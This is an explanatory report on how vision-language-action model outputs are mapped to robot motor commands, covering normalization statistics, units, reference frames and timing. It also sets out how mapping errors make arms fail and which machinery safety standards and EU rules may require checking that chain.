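# Robot and embodied AI safety standards: what they require for action mappings, units and controller conventions

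## How a model's output becomes robot motion

For most of their history, industrial robots have followed programs that a person wrote line by line, with commands such as "move to this position at this speed" and "close the gripper". A vision-language-action (VLA) model replaces the program with a neural network. It takes camera images and an instruction in ordinary language, such as "put the cup on the shelf", and outputs robot actions as a short list of numbers. Motors can't use these numbers directly, so other software has to turn each one into a movement of a particular joint or tool, in the right unit and direction and at the right moment.

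The action interface is everything between the model's output and the command the robot's controller executes. It includes the action mapping, the rule that turns each number in the output into a physical command for a particular joint, axis or gripper. The mapping has to match the controller convention, which defines a command's unit, sign, reference frame and rate, and whether it is absolute or relative.

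In *Same Weights, Different Robot*, Tai (2026) expresses the conversion from model output to robot action as a = C(U(z)), where z is the model's output on its standard scale, U restores the physical scale, C applies the controller conventions, and a is the action that reaches the robot. A policy is the rule that picks an action from what the robot observes. Tai argues that two robots with the same file of trained weights, or checkpoint, run different policies if their U or C differs, because the same output moves them differently. Tai therefore considers it a mistake to identify a policy by its checkpoint, as developers usually do.

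### From camera image to motor

OpenVLA, an open model from 2024, produces a typical output of seven numbers from a camera image and an instruction. Three give the shift of the end-effector (the hand or tool at the end of the arm) along x, y and z, three give its rotation, and one is for the gripper.

The first step is decoding. OpenVLA emits tokens, as a chatbot does, and software has to translate them back into numbers. *Transferring Vision-Language-Action Models to Industry Applications* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenVLA divides the range of each number into 256 equal steps, with one token for each. Other models, such as Physical Intelligence's π0, generate continuous values directly. The decoder can also be a learned component, which adds its own errors, as the survey *Physical AI* (2026) points out.

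The decoded numbers are still on a standard scale, often −1 to 1. Training data mix quantities of very different sizes, such as joint angles in radians, hand movements of a few millimetres and gripper openings between 0 and 1, so developers rescale each quantity to a common range before training. They compute the values for this rescaling, called normalization statistics, from the training data. The deployment software needs the same values to reverse the rescaling.

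Li and colleagues list three common methods. Min-max scaling puts the smallest and largest training values at the ends of the range. Quantile scaling uses percentiles instead, often the 1st and 99th, so that a few outliers don't stretch the range. Z-score scaling subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, which leaves no fixed end points. Surveys are a poor guide to which model uses which method. Li and colleagues list π0 under z-score, while *FAN* (2026) lists the π series among models that use percentiles. Both could be right for different releases, but an integrator should rely on the files that come with the checkpoint.

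Models of the OpenVLA type store those statistics in config.json, under norm_stats, with a separate block for each training dataset. One such file on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, also holds a mask of seven true-or-false entries. Only the seventh, for the gripper, is false, so the gripper value is not rescaled. Whoever deploys the model selects a block with the unnorm_key parameter. OpenVLA's sample code sets it to bridge_orig, the block for a dataset recorded on one kind of arm. *Normalization statistics*, a page of π0 documentation that a user has copied to Hugging Face, lists nine sets of statistics for different robot set-ups, with names such as trossen and ur5e.

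After this step the numbers are back at their physical scale. The control mode determines whether they set joint or tool position, velocity or force, and whether they are absolute values or changes from the present state. The controller calculates the forces needed to follow position commands, but torque commands leave much of the job of keeping the arm stable to the model. Different modes can use the same output format. In the π0 documentation, an ordinary Franka arm takes seven joint angles and a gripper value, while a Franka arm in the DROID set-up takes seven joint velocities and a gripper value.

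Relative commands also need a starting point, and the literature has no standard terms for it. *When Do Discrete Actions Make Good Continuous Controllers?* (2026) uses "delta" for an action that starts from the pose the arm reached at the previous step, and "relative" for one that starts from the arm's pose when the model makes its prediction. *Demystifying Action Space Design for Robotic Manipulation Policies* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) calls the second kind a "chunk-wise delta". Its "step-wise delta" starts from the previous predicted state, even if the arm did not reach it.

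In Feng and colleagues' tests on a real single-arm robot, chunk-wise deltas outperformed step-wise ones in all three tasks, by roughly 10% or more on average. They explain that adding up step-wise increments also adds up their errors, so the worst-case error grows in proportion to the number of steps. A model card that says only "delta actions" is therefore incomplete, because it doesn't specify which kind of delta the model uses.

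A motion command also depends on its reference frame, the set of axes along which its values are measured. If the tool sits at 90° to the robot's base, a positive x movement goes in different directions in the tool's frame and the base's frame. Conventions can differ even within one program. robosuite's *Composite Controllers* documents a robot simulator in which one tool-pose controller takes rotations about the world's axes and another takes them about the tool's axes.

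Positions refer to the tool centre point (TCP), a point on the tool defined in the controller. A longer gripper needs a new TCP setting. Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Robotics*, describe a system in which grasp positions arrive in the camera's frame. The calling program has to convert them to the robot's frame and then apply any TCP correction.

Units and signs get less discussion, perhaps because they look trivial. The π0 documentation gives joint angles in radians, measured from the zero position reported by each robot's own software library, except on ALOHA arms, where the standard code uses a slightly different convention. Its gripper scale runs from 0 (fully open) to 1 (fully closed). In *PDRVLA* (2026), the gripper value is the target opening, so a larger number means a more open hand. The model uses relative commands for the arm and an absolute one for the gripper. *Beyond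 Behaviour* (2026), a safety evaluation that ran several VLAs in one simulator, had to convert units and the gripper convention to make the outputs comparable.

A relative position command sets the distance a robot should move, and the control rate determines its speed by setting the time available for the move. *Elucidating the Design Space of End-to-end Latent Representation Learning in World Action* (2026) reports that training datasets range from 3 actions per second for RT-1 to 30 for some recent two-armed collections. The π0 documentation lists 15, 20 or 50 actions per second, depending on the robot.

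Many current models also predict several actions at once, called a chunk, and the robot carries out some or all of them before the model processes a new image. Chunking makes motion smoother and reduces how often the model has to run, as *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) explains, but the later actions are based on an older image. Li and colleagues list a chunk of 50 actions for π0. At 50 actions a second, a robot that executes the full chunk starts the last action at least 0.98 seconds after the camera captured the image.

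The controller comes last. For a position target, a common rule sets each joint's torque as follows:

torque = stiffness × (target angle − measured angle) + damping × (target velocity − measured velocity) + compensation for gravity and friction

The control loop runs much faster than the model. In robosuite, it repeats several times on the same target before the next action arrives. Stiffness and damping are also configurable, and they determine how hard the arm pushes when something blocks its way. With different stiffness and damping settings, the same command can therefore produce the same path in free air but very different forces on contact.

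### One action worked through

Suppose the first number in a model's output, which sets movement along x, is 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1. Suppose also that the developer used quantile scaling, and that the 1st percentile of the training data for this number is −0.8 and the 99th is 0.9. The training data contain controller inputs, which also run from −1 to 1, so the value is scaled twice.

1. Find where 0.5 lies between the two ends of the model's scale: (0.5 + 1) / 2 = 0.75, or three quarters of the way up.
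2. Go three quarters of the way from the lower percentile to the upper one: −0.8 + 0.75 × (0.9 − (−0.8)) = 0.475. This is the controller input.
3. Apply the controller's scale, at which an input of 1 means 0.05 m: 0.475 × 0.05 m = 0.02375 m, or 23.75 mm.

If the commands are relative and use the robot's base frame, the controller sets a target 23.75 mm from the tool's current position in the base's positive x direction. At 20 such commands a second, an arm that reached each target before the next command would average 475 mm per second.

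The scale of 0.05 comes from a sample configuration in robosuite, which clips inputs to between −1 and 1 and maps them to between −0.05 and 0.05. The configuration gives no unit for position, so this example assumes metres, which an integrator would have to confirm. The scale also varies between controllers. BEHAVIOR's *osc controller*, from another simulator, has a default of 0.2, which would turn the same input into a move of 95 mm.

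Step 1 is also easy to omit. Tai writes the reversal as the lower percentile plus z times the distance between the percentiles, which is correct if z runs from 0 to 1. For a model whose scale runs from −1 to 1, that formula gives 0.05 instead of 0.475, so the robot moves 2.5 mm.

Three parties usually split responsibility for the values in this chain: the model developer, the robot maker, and the integrator (the firm that builds the robot into a working installation). The division below is typical, though contracts and in-house projects can change it.

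| Value | File or setting that holds it | Usual owner |
|---|---|---|
| Output scale (−1 to 1) and order of the numbers | Model code and documentation | Model developer |
| Percentiles (−0.8 and 0.9) | norm_stats in config.json, or a statistics file beside the checkpoint | Model developer; integrator after retraining on new data |
| Choice among several sets of statistics | unnorm_key (OpenVLA), asset_id (π0) | Integrator |
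| Controller scale (0.05 m) | output_min and output_max in the controller configuration (robosuite) | Integrator, often starting from a default |
| Relative or absolute position | control_delta (robosuite) | Integrator |
| Joint zero positions and signs | The robot's interface library | Robot maker |
| Tool centre point | Robot controller settings | Integrator |
| Command rate and actions executed per prediction | Deployment program | Integrator, following the model developer |

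A team that retrains π0 on its own robot can keep the original percentiles or compute new ones. The documentation on Hugging Face recommends trying both and keeping whichever works better. This is reasonable advice for performance, but it means that two installations of nominally the same model can differ at this step. Only the integrator can see all the values together, and the integrator chose only some of them.

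### What a safety standard is

Machinery safety standards come in three types. Type-A standards cover basic concepts for all machines; the main one is ISO 12100, on risk assessment. Type-B standards cover one aspect of safety, or one kind of protective device, across many machines. ISO 13849-1, for example, covers the safety-related parts of control systems. Type-C standards cover one kind of machine. ISO 10218-1 (*Robotics — Safety requirements*, 2025) is the type-C standard for industrial robots, and where it differs from a type-A or type-B standard, its provisions take precedence for robots built to it. It treats the robot as partly completed machinery. A second part, ISO 10218-2, covers the robot once an integrator has built it into an application, which is usually when a learned model and its action interface are added.

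Much of this work concerns safety functions, which are control functions, such as speed monitoring, whose failure would immediately increase the risk of injury. ISO 13849-1 grades their reliability in performance levels from a to e. Level d corresponds to an average of less than one dangerous failure in a million hours. A speed limit is safety-rated if it is enforced by a function of a stated reliability, and it should stop an arm that moves too fast whatever the model outputs. The ordinary software that converted 0.5 into 23.75 mm normally has no performance level.

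Standards also distinguish verification from validation. Verification means checking that something meets its specification, which here would mean feeding 0.5 into the installed chain and confirming a command of 23.75 mm. Validation means checking that the finished system is safe and fit for its intended use, for example that a robot making such moves can load a machine without striking the person next to it. A system can pass either check and fail the other. Verification also requires a written specification. If nobody has written down that 0.5 should produce 23.75 mm, a technician who measures 95 mm has no basis for calling it wrong.

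ISO standards are voluntary. A standard binds a company only when a law refers to it, a contract requires it, or a court uses it to judge whether the company took reasonable care, and this varies by country. ISO 10218-1 has headings for the tool centre point setting, the payload setting and the parameterization of safety functions (setting their values, such as a speed limit), but none for the output of a learned model. Does any standard, in robotics or elsewhere, require someone to check the whole chain from model output to motor command before the robot is used?

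## What happens when the mapping is wrong

A wrong mapping rarely stops the software. OpenVLA's released code, *modeling prismatic*, checks that the statistics a user selects exist in the model's configuration file, but it cannot check whether they belong to the robot being controlled. With the wrong statistics, it still returns seven numbers of ordinary size, and the arm still moves, in a way that depends on which part of the mapping is wrong.

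| Kind of error | Example | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | The controller multiplies by 0.2 m, but the training set-up used 0.05 m | Heads the right way, but each step is four times too long and it overshoots |
| Unit | Joint angles in radians go to a controller that takes degrees | Barely moves, because every angle is 57 times too small; the opposite mix-up drives joints towards their end stops |
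| Sign | A joint counts upwards in the opposite direction | Moves smoothly away from the target; corrections based on camera images also go the wrong way |
| Zero offset | Zero means "arm stretched out" in one software version and "middle of the range" in the next | Ends in the wrong pose, off by the same angle each time; relative commands still work |
| Reference frame | The controller applies a move in the tool's frame along the base's axes | Moves the right distance in the wrong direction, and the direction changes as the wrist turns |
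| Absolute against relative | The controller treats a target position as a change from the present position | Keeps moving when it should stop at the target |
| Gripper range | Values from 0 to 1 go to a gripper that takes −1 to 1 | Stops halfway at one end of its travel, or closes when it should open |
| Timing | Actions run at the wrong rate, or from the wrong place in a chunk | Moves at the wrong speed, repeats or skips motion, or closes the gripper in the wrong place |

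The scale error in the first row is the gap between the BEHAVIOR and robosuite defaults.

A unit error can also cause a direction error when the controller clips its inputs. robosuite clips every input to the controller's range before scaling it. Suppose a model outputs a movement of 30 mm in x and 10 mm in y, and someone passes 30 and 10 to a controller that accepts inputs from −1 to 1. Clipping turns both into 1, so the arm takes the longest step it can at 45° instead of moving mostly along x. Someone watching the arm may then look for a coordinate frame error instead of a unit error.

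### Cases from developers and users

Hugging Face changed three parts of the mapping at once in LeRobot, its open-source library for robot learning. Hugging Face's *Backward compatibility* documents the change for the SO100 and SO101 arms. Joint positions used to be in degrees, with zero at the arm stretched out horizontally. They now run by default from −100 to 100, with zero in the middle of each joint's range, and the shoulder joint counts in the opposite direction. To replay an old recording, a user has to switch the new software to degrees and apply two corrections:

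new shoulder angle = −(old shoulder angle − 90)

new elbow angle = old elbow angle − 90

Hugging Face warns that old recordings "will replay incorrectly" if loaded directly. The outputs of a model trained on them need the same corrections as the recordings.

If a user sets the units to degrees but forgets the corrections, the elbow is off by 90° at every position, while the shoulder's error depends on its position. An old shoulder command of 0° should become 90°, and an old command of 90° should become 0°, so the shoulder is off by 90° in opposite directions at those two angles. An old command of 45° should stay at 45°, so a technician who tested the shoulder only at that angle would find nothing wrong.

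In another case the robot moved incorrectly even though its configuration file was correct, so reading the settings would not have revealed the fault. YukiShirai (2024), in *OSC controller with control_delta=False does not work in 1.5.0*, reported that a robosuite controller set to take absolute positions still treated them as relative moves. With a scale of 0.05 m, a request for x = 0.4 would become a 20 mm move in the positive x direction, and the controller would set a new relative move at every command.

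Users often can't tell which error is present. In *Verify openvla in robosuite*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user connected OpenVLA to a simulated arm and asked it to pick up a cube. The arm should have moved down, but the vertical output was always positive. The user had selected the bridge_orig statistics, multiplied the position outputs by 100 to suit the controller's sensitivity, and converted the gripper value from a 0-to-1 range to a −1-to-1 range.

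Neither of the two conversions can have reversed the vertical direction, so the remaining possible causes are the reference frame, the statistics, the camera view and the model itself. A reply recommended tracing every coordinate transformation and fine-tuning the model, but the thread closed without a solution. The gripper conversion may be a second problem. It doubles the value and subtracts 1, which corrects the range but keeps the direction, so it works only if a larger number means the same thing (open or closed) before and after the conversion.

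Timing errors can make a robot fail even when every action value is correct. *Same Path, Less Time* (Chen, 2026) studied these errors with π0.5, a successor of π0, on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks for a robot arm. The arm keeps executing its old chunk of actions while the model computes a new one. When the new chunk arrives, its first few actions describe motion that the arm has already made, so Chen's method skips them. When Chen started each chunk at its first action instead, success fell from 93.5% to 71% over 200 trials.

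The gripper takes up to 12 control steps to open or close, however fast the arm moves. Chen calculates that an arm moving at twice its normal speed can be about 40 mm ahead of where it should be when the fingers close. Without a rule that slows the arm while the gripper opens or closes, the success rate was 86%.

Changing only the speed can also make a policy fail more often. In *FreeSpeed*, Hu, Shan and colleagues (2026) doubled the speed of policies for ten LIBERO tasks by skipping every other action and doubling the ones that remained. Average success fell from 89% to 46%, while at half speed it was 84%. A wrong command rate would probably have a similar effect, because it also changes how fast the arm covers the planned path.

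### Tai's replay experiments

In several of these cases, the model or the camera could also have contributed to the failure. Tai designed an experiment that changes only the normalization statistics.

According to Tai, an executable policy has five parts: the learned model, the software that prepares its inputs, the scale of its outputs, the statistics that restore physical values, and the controller conventions. Two installations run the same policy only if they send the controller the same actions with the same probabilities for every history of observations.

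Tai then gives the difference that wrong statistics make to a command. For each number in the output that the statistics rescale:

difference = (low_wrong − low_right) + z × (width_wrong − width_right)

Here z is the model's output, "low" is the 1st percentile in each set of statistics, and "width" is the distance from the 1st percentile to the 99th. The first term shifts every action by the same amount, and the second stretches or shrinks each one.

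The shift matters most when the arm should stand still. Suppose the right percentiles are −0.8 and 0.9, as in the worked example above, and the wrong ones are −0.5 and 0.9. On Tai's scale, a zero-motion command has z = 0.8 / 1.7 = 0.47. The formula gives 0.3 + 0.47 × (1.4 − 1.7), or about 0.16, so the arm creeps along that axis whenever it should hold its position.

The formula doesn't depend on the model, so anyone with both sets of statistics can compute the difference before the robot moves. Tai's tool for this, ExecSpec, scales recorded actions with the right statistics, decodes them with the candidate statistics and reports the distance between the two results. Tai calls this distance "drift" and measures it across the six numbers that control the arm's movement.

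To find out whether drift matters, Tai took 30 human demonstrations from each of LIBERO's four suites: Goal, Spatial, Object and Long. The procedure was as follows:

1. Scale the recorded actions with the suite's own statistics.
2. Decode them with the same statistics, replay them in the simulator, and keep only the demonstrations that succeed.
3. Decode the same scaled actions with statistics from another suite, or from a mixture of suites, and replay them from the same starting state.

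The substitutes are files someone could plausibly copy by mistake from a related experiment. Tai also blended the right and wrong statistics in 25% steps for two of the suites to see how success changes with the size of the error. The table gives the number of successful replays.

| Suite (replays kept) | Statistics used instead | 25% wrong | 50% wrong | 75% wrong | Fully wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
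| Goal (28) | Spatial | 22 | 18 | 13 | 8 |
| Goal (28) | Long | 17 | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| Goal (28) | Mixed | 20 | 15 | 9 | 5 |
| Spatial (26) | Goal | 20 | 14 | 7 | 4 |
| Spatial (26) | Long | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Spatial (26) | Mixed | 14 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Object (28) | Goal, Spatial, Long or mixed | – | – | – | 0 for each |
| Long (23) | Goal or Spatial | – | – | – | 0 for each |
| Long (23) | Mixed | – | – | – | 1 |

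With Long's statistics, success on Goal fell from 28 of 28 to 2 of 28, and on Spatial from 26 of 26 to 0 of 26. With every substitute, success on Object fell from 28 of 28 to 0 of 28, and on Long from 23 of 23 to 0 or 1. Across all 13 full substitutions, 23 of 343 replays succeeded.

The partial errors may be more relevant in practice, since a team that recomputes statistics on slightly different data will usually get values close to the old ones. With an error 25% of the full size, 102 of 162 replays succeeded, so more than a third failed. Success didn't always fall as the error grew. Goal with Long's statistics went from 0 successes at 75% to 2 at 100%. Tai explains that a path can fail with one error and work with a larger one, depending on how the gripper meets the object.

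Tai ruled out several other explanations. All 28 Goal replays still succeeded when Tai replaced the statistics with an identical copy. The gripper values never changed, so a reversed gripper can't explain the failures. Turning off a filter that removes idle frames didn't change the results for fully wrong statistics.

Replays with larger drift failed more often. On Goal, 29% of replays failed when the average drift was below 0.05, and 95% failed when it was between 0.15 and 0.20. But no value is obviously safe. With the mixed statistics on Goal, only 0.3% of frames exceeded a drift of 0.20, yet 23 of the 28 replays failed. An integrator who used 0.20 as a pass mark would have approved nearly every frame of a mapping that failed in most replays. Tai says that 0.20 is a reporting scale and not a safety threshold.

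These results have limits, most of which Tai acknowledges. The experiments were all run in simulation. The samples are small, so 2 successes in 28 is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 2% to 23%. The actions came from recorded demonstrations, not from a model. This isolates the effect of the statistics well, but a model with a camera might notice that the arm is about to miss the bowl and correct it, which a replay can't do. The experiments measured whether the arm finished its task, but a failed task isn't necessarily dangerous, and they didn't test whether the arm would have hit anybody.

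### Does the formula match OpenVLA's code?

As noted in the worked example above, Tai's decoding rule, low + z × width, is correct only for outputs from 0 to 1. In *modeling prismatic*, OpenVLA's outputs run from −1 to 1, and the code decodes them as:

action = low + 0.5 × (z + 1) × width

For the same z, Tai's rule, which the paper labels "OpenVLA-style", gives a result that is too low by 0.5 × (1 − z) × width. The error is zero at z = 1, half the range at z = 0, and the whole range at z = −1.

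This should not affect the replay results, because Tai scaled and decoded the demonstrations with the same convention, so the choice of range cancels out. Whether the intermediate number runs from 0 to 1 or from −1 to 1, an action 30% of the way up the right range is decoded to 30% of the way up the wrong one. The test with an identical copy of the statistics produced no drift, which supports this.

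Tai's separate check of the "OpenVLA-style" interface is less informative. Tai decodes a set of actions directly and compares the result with the displacement formula. The two agree to within 0.0000001, but both use the 0-to-1 convention, so their agreement is no evidence about OpenVLA's own decoder.

The displacement formula predicts the wrong drift for real OpenVLA outputs unless z is first replaced with (z + 1) / 2. This error is itself a decoding mismatch in a paper about decoding mismatches, and it illustrates how easy they are to miss.

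### How much motion a drift causes

Drift is measured in the controller's input units, so converting it to physical movement requires LIBERO's scale and command rate. Hu and colleagues report in *FreeSpeed* that LIBERO clips each input to between −1 and 1 and maps a full input to 0.05 m of movement or 0.5 radians of rotation. Chen gives the control step as 50 milliseconds, or 20 commands a second.

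When Tai decoded Goal's actions with Long's statistics, the average drift was 0.11 on the vertical axis and also 0.11 on one of the rotations. On the vertical axis:

0.11 × 0.05 m = 5.5 mm per step

5.5 mm × 20 steps per second = 110 mm per second, or 0.11 m/s

The same drift in rotation is 0.055 radians per step, about 3°, or 63° per second.

The figures above are for commanded motion, and the simulated arm moves less. Chen applied constant commands to LIBERO's arm and measured 12.8 mm of travel per unit of input, about a quarter of the nominal 50 mm. At that rate, a drift of 0.11 moves the arm about 1.4 mm per step, or 28 mm per second.

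The likely reason is that the arm doesn't reach its target within 50 milliseconds, and the next relative command starts from wherever the arm is. A rough calculation supports this. With the stiffness of 150 in robosuite's sample configuration, and just enough damping to prevent oscillation, an arm in steady motion covers about 13 mm per step, close to Chen's measurement. A stiffer controller would bring the arm nearer to the full 110 mm per second, so the same statistics error would be worse on some robots than on others.

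Even at 28 mm per second, a drift that kept the same direction for five seconds would leave the gripper 140 mm from where it should be, more than enough to miss a cup or press down into a table. Tai reports the drift's average size but not its direction, so the real displacement could be smaller. Either speed is also slow enough that it might never trip a safety-rated speed limit.

### Models that can see and correct

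Tests on physical arms suggest that camera feedback often isn't enough to make up for a wrong mapping, even though a model that gets a new image every few actions can in principle detect that the arm is off course.

*FAN* compared five ways of choosing normalization statistics on a pair of PiPER-X arms. A π0.5 model learned five tasks, some for one arm and some for two, one after another in four sequences. The experimenters ran each task ten times and scored it from 0 to 100 according to how many steps the robot completed.

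Two of the five methods train the model in the same way, with each task's own statistics, and differ only at deployment. The method that decodes each task with that task's statistics had an average final score of 62.0, while the one that decodes every task with the first task's statistics scored 25.9. The lower score still overstates how well the model performs with the wrong statistics, because it includes the first task, for which the statistics were right. In one sequence the average was 22.0, and a perfect score on the first task would account for 20 of those points.

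*FAN*'s own method, which computes one set of statistics from eight calibration recordings and never changes it, scored 95.3. But it also trains the model on that scale, so 62.0 is the fairer baseline for measuring the damage from a deployment mismatch. The experiments changed the statistics for the robot's measured joint positions, which the model receives as input, as well as those for its actions, so some of the loss may come from the input side.

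The same tests show that a mapping can be consistent between training and deployment and still be a poor choice. Making the range 2.5 times wider in both lowered scores by about 24 points in the two sequences tested. A wider range turns the same small error in the model's output into a larger error at the arm. Recomputing the statistics at every round of training lowered scores on earlier tasks by 22.7 points on average. An integrator who retrains a model and refreshes its statistics may therefore degrade skills that have already been tested.

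Lee, Baek and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion by studying mechanical faults in *Taming VLAs Under Robot Execution Errors*. Worn gears, friction and heavy loads can keep an arm from moving as commanded, and models often fail even when they receive new images. Their method compares the commanded motion with the arm's actual motion and adjusts the model as it runs. It raised the average success rate by more than 30 percentage points on each of two physical arms.

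That remedy would probably not catch wrong statistics, though. The arm would carry out the wrong command accurately, so the commanded and measured motions would agree. The method also converts measured motion back to the model's scale using the same factors that the installation uses for its commands, so an error in those factors could cancel out.

### Is this just a configuration bug?

A sceptic could accept all these results but argue that someone simply loaded the wrong file and that loading the right one fixes the problem. Every software team has bugs like that, and few of these bugs require a theory of policy identity.

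Tai anticipates this objection. According to Tai, people who speak of a configuration error mean an accidental departure from a fixed policy, but under Tai's definition the wrong file produces a different policy. Tai adds that the mismatch can be detected before anything fails, because the displacement can be calculated from the two files alone.

The first part of this reply is a definition, which the sceptic can reject. The second part doesn't separate these errors from ordinary bugs either, since good tests catch many ordinary bugs before they do harm. The sceptic is right that the cause is a configuration bug.

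The bug may still be serious, and it may need a safety review rather than just a fix by the software team. A model's checkpoint doesn't by itself determine how the robot moves, so a review that approves only the checkpoint hasn't approved the robot's movement. This is the useful part of Tai's argument, and it holds whatever one calls the error.

LeRobot also changed where it stores normalization statistics. Older models kept them inside the weights file, so two installations with the same file had the same statistics. According to Hugging Face, the statistics are now in separate processing steps outside the weights, and the sample code fills them in from whichever dataset the user has loaded. There are good engineering reasons for this change, but a digital fingerprint of the weights file no longer covers the statistics.

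The best-known bug of this kind caused NASA to lose the Mars Climate Orbiter as it arrived at Mars in September 1999. Software on the ground reported the effect of thruster firings in pound-force seconds, but the navigation software read the numbers as newton-seconds, so each firing seemed 4.45 times weaker than it was. The orbiter passed about 57 km above the surface, far lower than planned. NASA's investigation board found that the project's written interface specification required newton-seconds. The ground software didn't follow it, and the project's tests didn't catch the difference.

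These experiments can't show whether a wrong action mapping has ever injured anyone. Tai's arm was simulated, and *FAN* scored tasks, not contact with people. Tracing an injury to the mapping would also be difficult. Investigators would need a record of the statistics and controller settings active at the time, and a wrong mapping produces no error message to prompt them to look. If someone had since restarted the robot with the right file, the arm would behave normally.

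## Finding which standards and laws apply

The standards and laws that apply to a robot determine whether anyone had a duty to check its action mapping. To find them, an integrator has to look more at the robot's job and who can come near it than at its shape. According to Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026), a summary of a guide in the French trade journal Robot Magazine, the same humanoid can fall under one set of standards on a production line and another as a service robot. The kind of software hardly affects the choice, because the main robot safety standards have no separate category for robots that run a learned model.

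### Choosing by robot and place of use

ISO 10218:2025 covers fixed arms in factories and other workplaces, with separate parts for robot makers and integrators. CEN's *EN ISO 10218-1:2025* (2025), the European edition of Part 1, excludes places where the public, children or adults who are not at work have access. An arm that makes coffee within reach of customers would therefore need a different standard from an identical arm that loads a machine. In the US, the Association for Advancing Automation (A3), a trade body, publishes the national version of both parts as ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025.

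For a robot that drives around a workplace, the applicable standard varies by country. The US has a separate standard for industrial mobile robots, R15.08. Part 1 (2020) covers the robot, and Part 2 (2023) covers its installation at a site. R15.08 distinguishes a bare mobile base, a base with an attachment such as a conveyor, and a base with an arm. Elsewhere, integrators usually apply ISO 3691-4 to the base and ISO 10218 to the arm.

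ISO 3691-4, last revised in 2023, is the standard for driverless industrial trucks, including automated forklifts and the low carts that move shelves in warehouses. The action mapping for a truck or mobile base is short, often just a forward speed and a turning rate, but an error in it can be serious. If the installation turns a command for 0.5 m/s into 1 m/s, the braking distance roughly quadruples, because it rises with the square of the speed.

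Home and care robots fall under ISO 13482. The 2014 edition covers mobile servant robots, robots that assist a person's movements, and robots that carry people. It excludes medical devices, so a robot that treats patients needs other standards. A new edition will extend ISO 13482 to service robots more generally. Le Fil Robotique reported in September 2026 that the new edition was in final approval but not yet published.

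Standards for legged and humanoid robots are the least settled. ISO is drafting ISO 25785-1 for industrial mobile robots that must balance actively, including two-legged ones. The older standards fit these robots badly, partly because cutting a walking robot's power can make it fall over. Le Fil Robotique describes the draft as the text most likely to cover a humanoid that walks around a factory, but ISO has announced no publication date. The guide it summarises reviewed five ISO texts on humanoid and legged robots and found that ISO had published none of them. Until that changes, an integrator has to start from a general risk assessment under ISO 12100 and borrow from the standards for arms and trucks where they fit.

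| Robot and place | Standard | Status in late 2026 | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed arm in a workplace | ISO 10218-1 and 10218-2 (2025) | Published; on the EU's list since 7 September 2026 | Voluntary; presumption of conformity under the EU's Machinery Directive until 19 January 2027 |
| Fixed arm in a US workplace | ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025 | Published | Voluntary; possible evidence in workplace safety cases |
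| Mobile robot in a US workplace | R15.08, Parts 1 (2020) and 2 (2023) | Published | Voluntary; possible evidence in workplace safety cases |
| Driverless truck, or mobile base outside the US | ISO 3691-4 (2023) | Published; the EU's September 2026 update made no change to it | Voluntary; an integrator should check the EU list for the edition it names |
| Home or care robot | ISO 13482 (2014) | Published; new edition in final approval in September | Voluntary; the 2014 edition is on the Machinery Directive list |
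| Legged or humanoid robot in industry | ISO 25785-1 | Draft, with no publication date | None yet |

### The EU's new machinery law

The Machinery Directive (2006/42/EC), the EU's main law on machine safety, applies until 19 January 2027. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, replaces it on 20 January 2027.

The Regulation's duties fall mainly on the manufacturer, and a company that builds a robot cell for its own factory counts as one. An assembly that lacks only the software for its intended application counts as a machine, so the Regulation still covers a robot sold without its model.

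Machines specially designed for research and for temporary use in laboratories are exempt. Many robots that run VLA models are in laboratories, but the exemption may not cover an ordinary arm from a catalogue, because it isn't specially designed for research. Household appliances that fall under the EU's rules for low-voltage or radio equipment are also exempt, and these could include some home robots.

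Under EU law, a standard becomes a harmonised standard when the European Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A manufacturer who follows it gets a presumption of conformity, which means authorities assume the machine meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. The manufacturer may use other methods, but then has to demonstrate that they work.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026), which took effect on 7 September 2026, cites both parts of ISO 10218:2025. IBF Solutions' *Current developments regarding ISO and IEC standards in the EU Official Journal* attributes the long wait for citation to a copyright dispute, not to any known fault in the standards. In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the public must have free access to harmonised standards. ISO and its electrical counterpart, IEC,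 went to court over the ruling, and the European standards bodies stopped proposing international standards for citation. They resumed in October 2025, after a settlement with ISO.

The new presumption ends in its present form on 20 January 2027, when the same decision repeals the entire list, 135 days after adding ISO 10218. Robot makers will then need a new list under the Machinery Regulation. According to IBF Solutions' *New Machinery Regulation*, the Commission hadn't published one as of 21 October 2026, but expected to do so before the end of the year and to carry over the vast majority of the current standards.

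Some of these standards may come back with restrictions. In October, Commission officials gave an example of how this could work for EN 1417, a standard for machines that roll rubber and plastics. The standard would not give a full presumption of conformity for protection against corruption or for the safety and reliability of control systems. If the Commission puts the same restrictions on ISO 10218, following that standard won't be enough to show compliance with these two requirements, which are the ones that come closest to covering action mappings.

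The Commission has asked the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for new standards on self-evolving machines and protection against corruption. The original deadline was 20 January 2026, and IBF Solutions reports that the two bodies missed it for some of the work.

### Does any clause reach an action mapping?

No clause of the Machinery Regulation mentions action mappings or the conversion of a model's output into commands. Several clauses could still apply to them, for example if an integrator changes the unnorm_key setting on a robot already in service so that the robot uses the wrong normalization statistics.

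The Regulation's safety requirements are in Annex III. Section 1.2.1 requires manufacturers to design control systems so that faults and errors in their logic don't lead to hazardous situations. The action interface is part of the control system, so a scale error that could drive the arm into a person would breach this requirement, whatever its cause. But the section doesn't specify how to prevent these situations, so a manufacturer can meet the requirement with a fence and an interlocked gate, without checking the mapping.

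Section 1.2.1 also prohibits uncontrolled changes to a machine's parameters where these could be hazardous. The rule dates from the Machinery Directive, but it fits normalization statistics well. If loading a different dataset in LeRobot can change how far the arm moves without anyone approving the change, an assessor could reasonably call it uncontrolled.

Machines with "self-evolving behaviour" have further requirements, including that their control systems must not make them act outside their defined task and movement space. None of the Regulation's 38 numbered definitions covers self-evolving behaviour. On a narrow reading, the term covers only systems that keep learning while in use. This would exclude most VLA models, because their weights stay the same until someone retrains them. On a broad reading, the term covers any behaviour that comes from machine learning.

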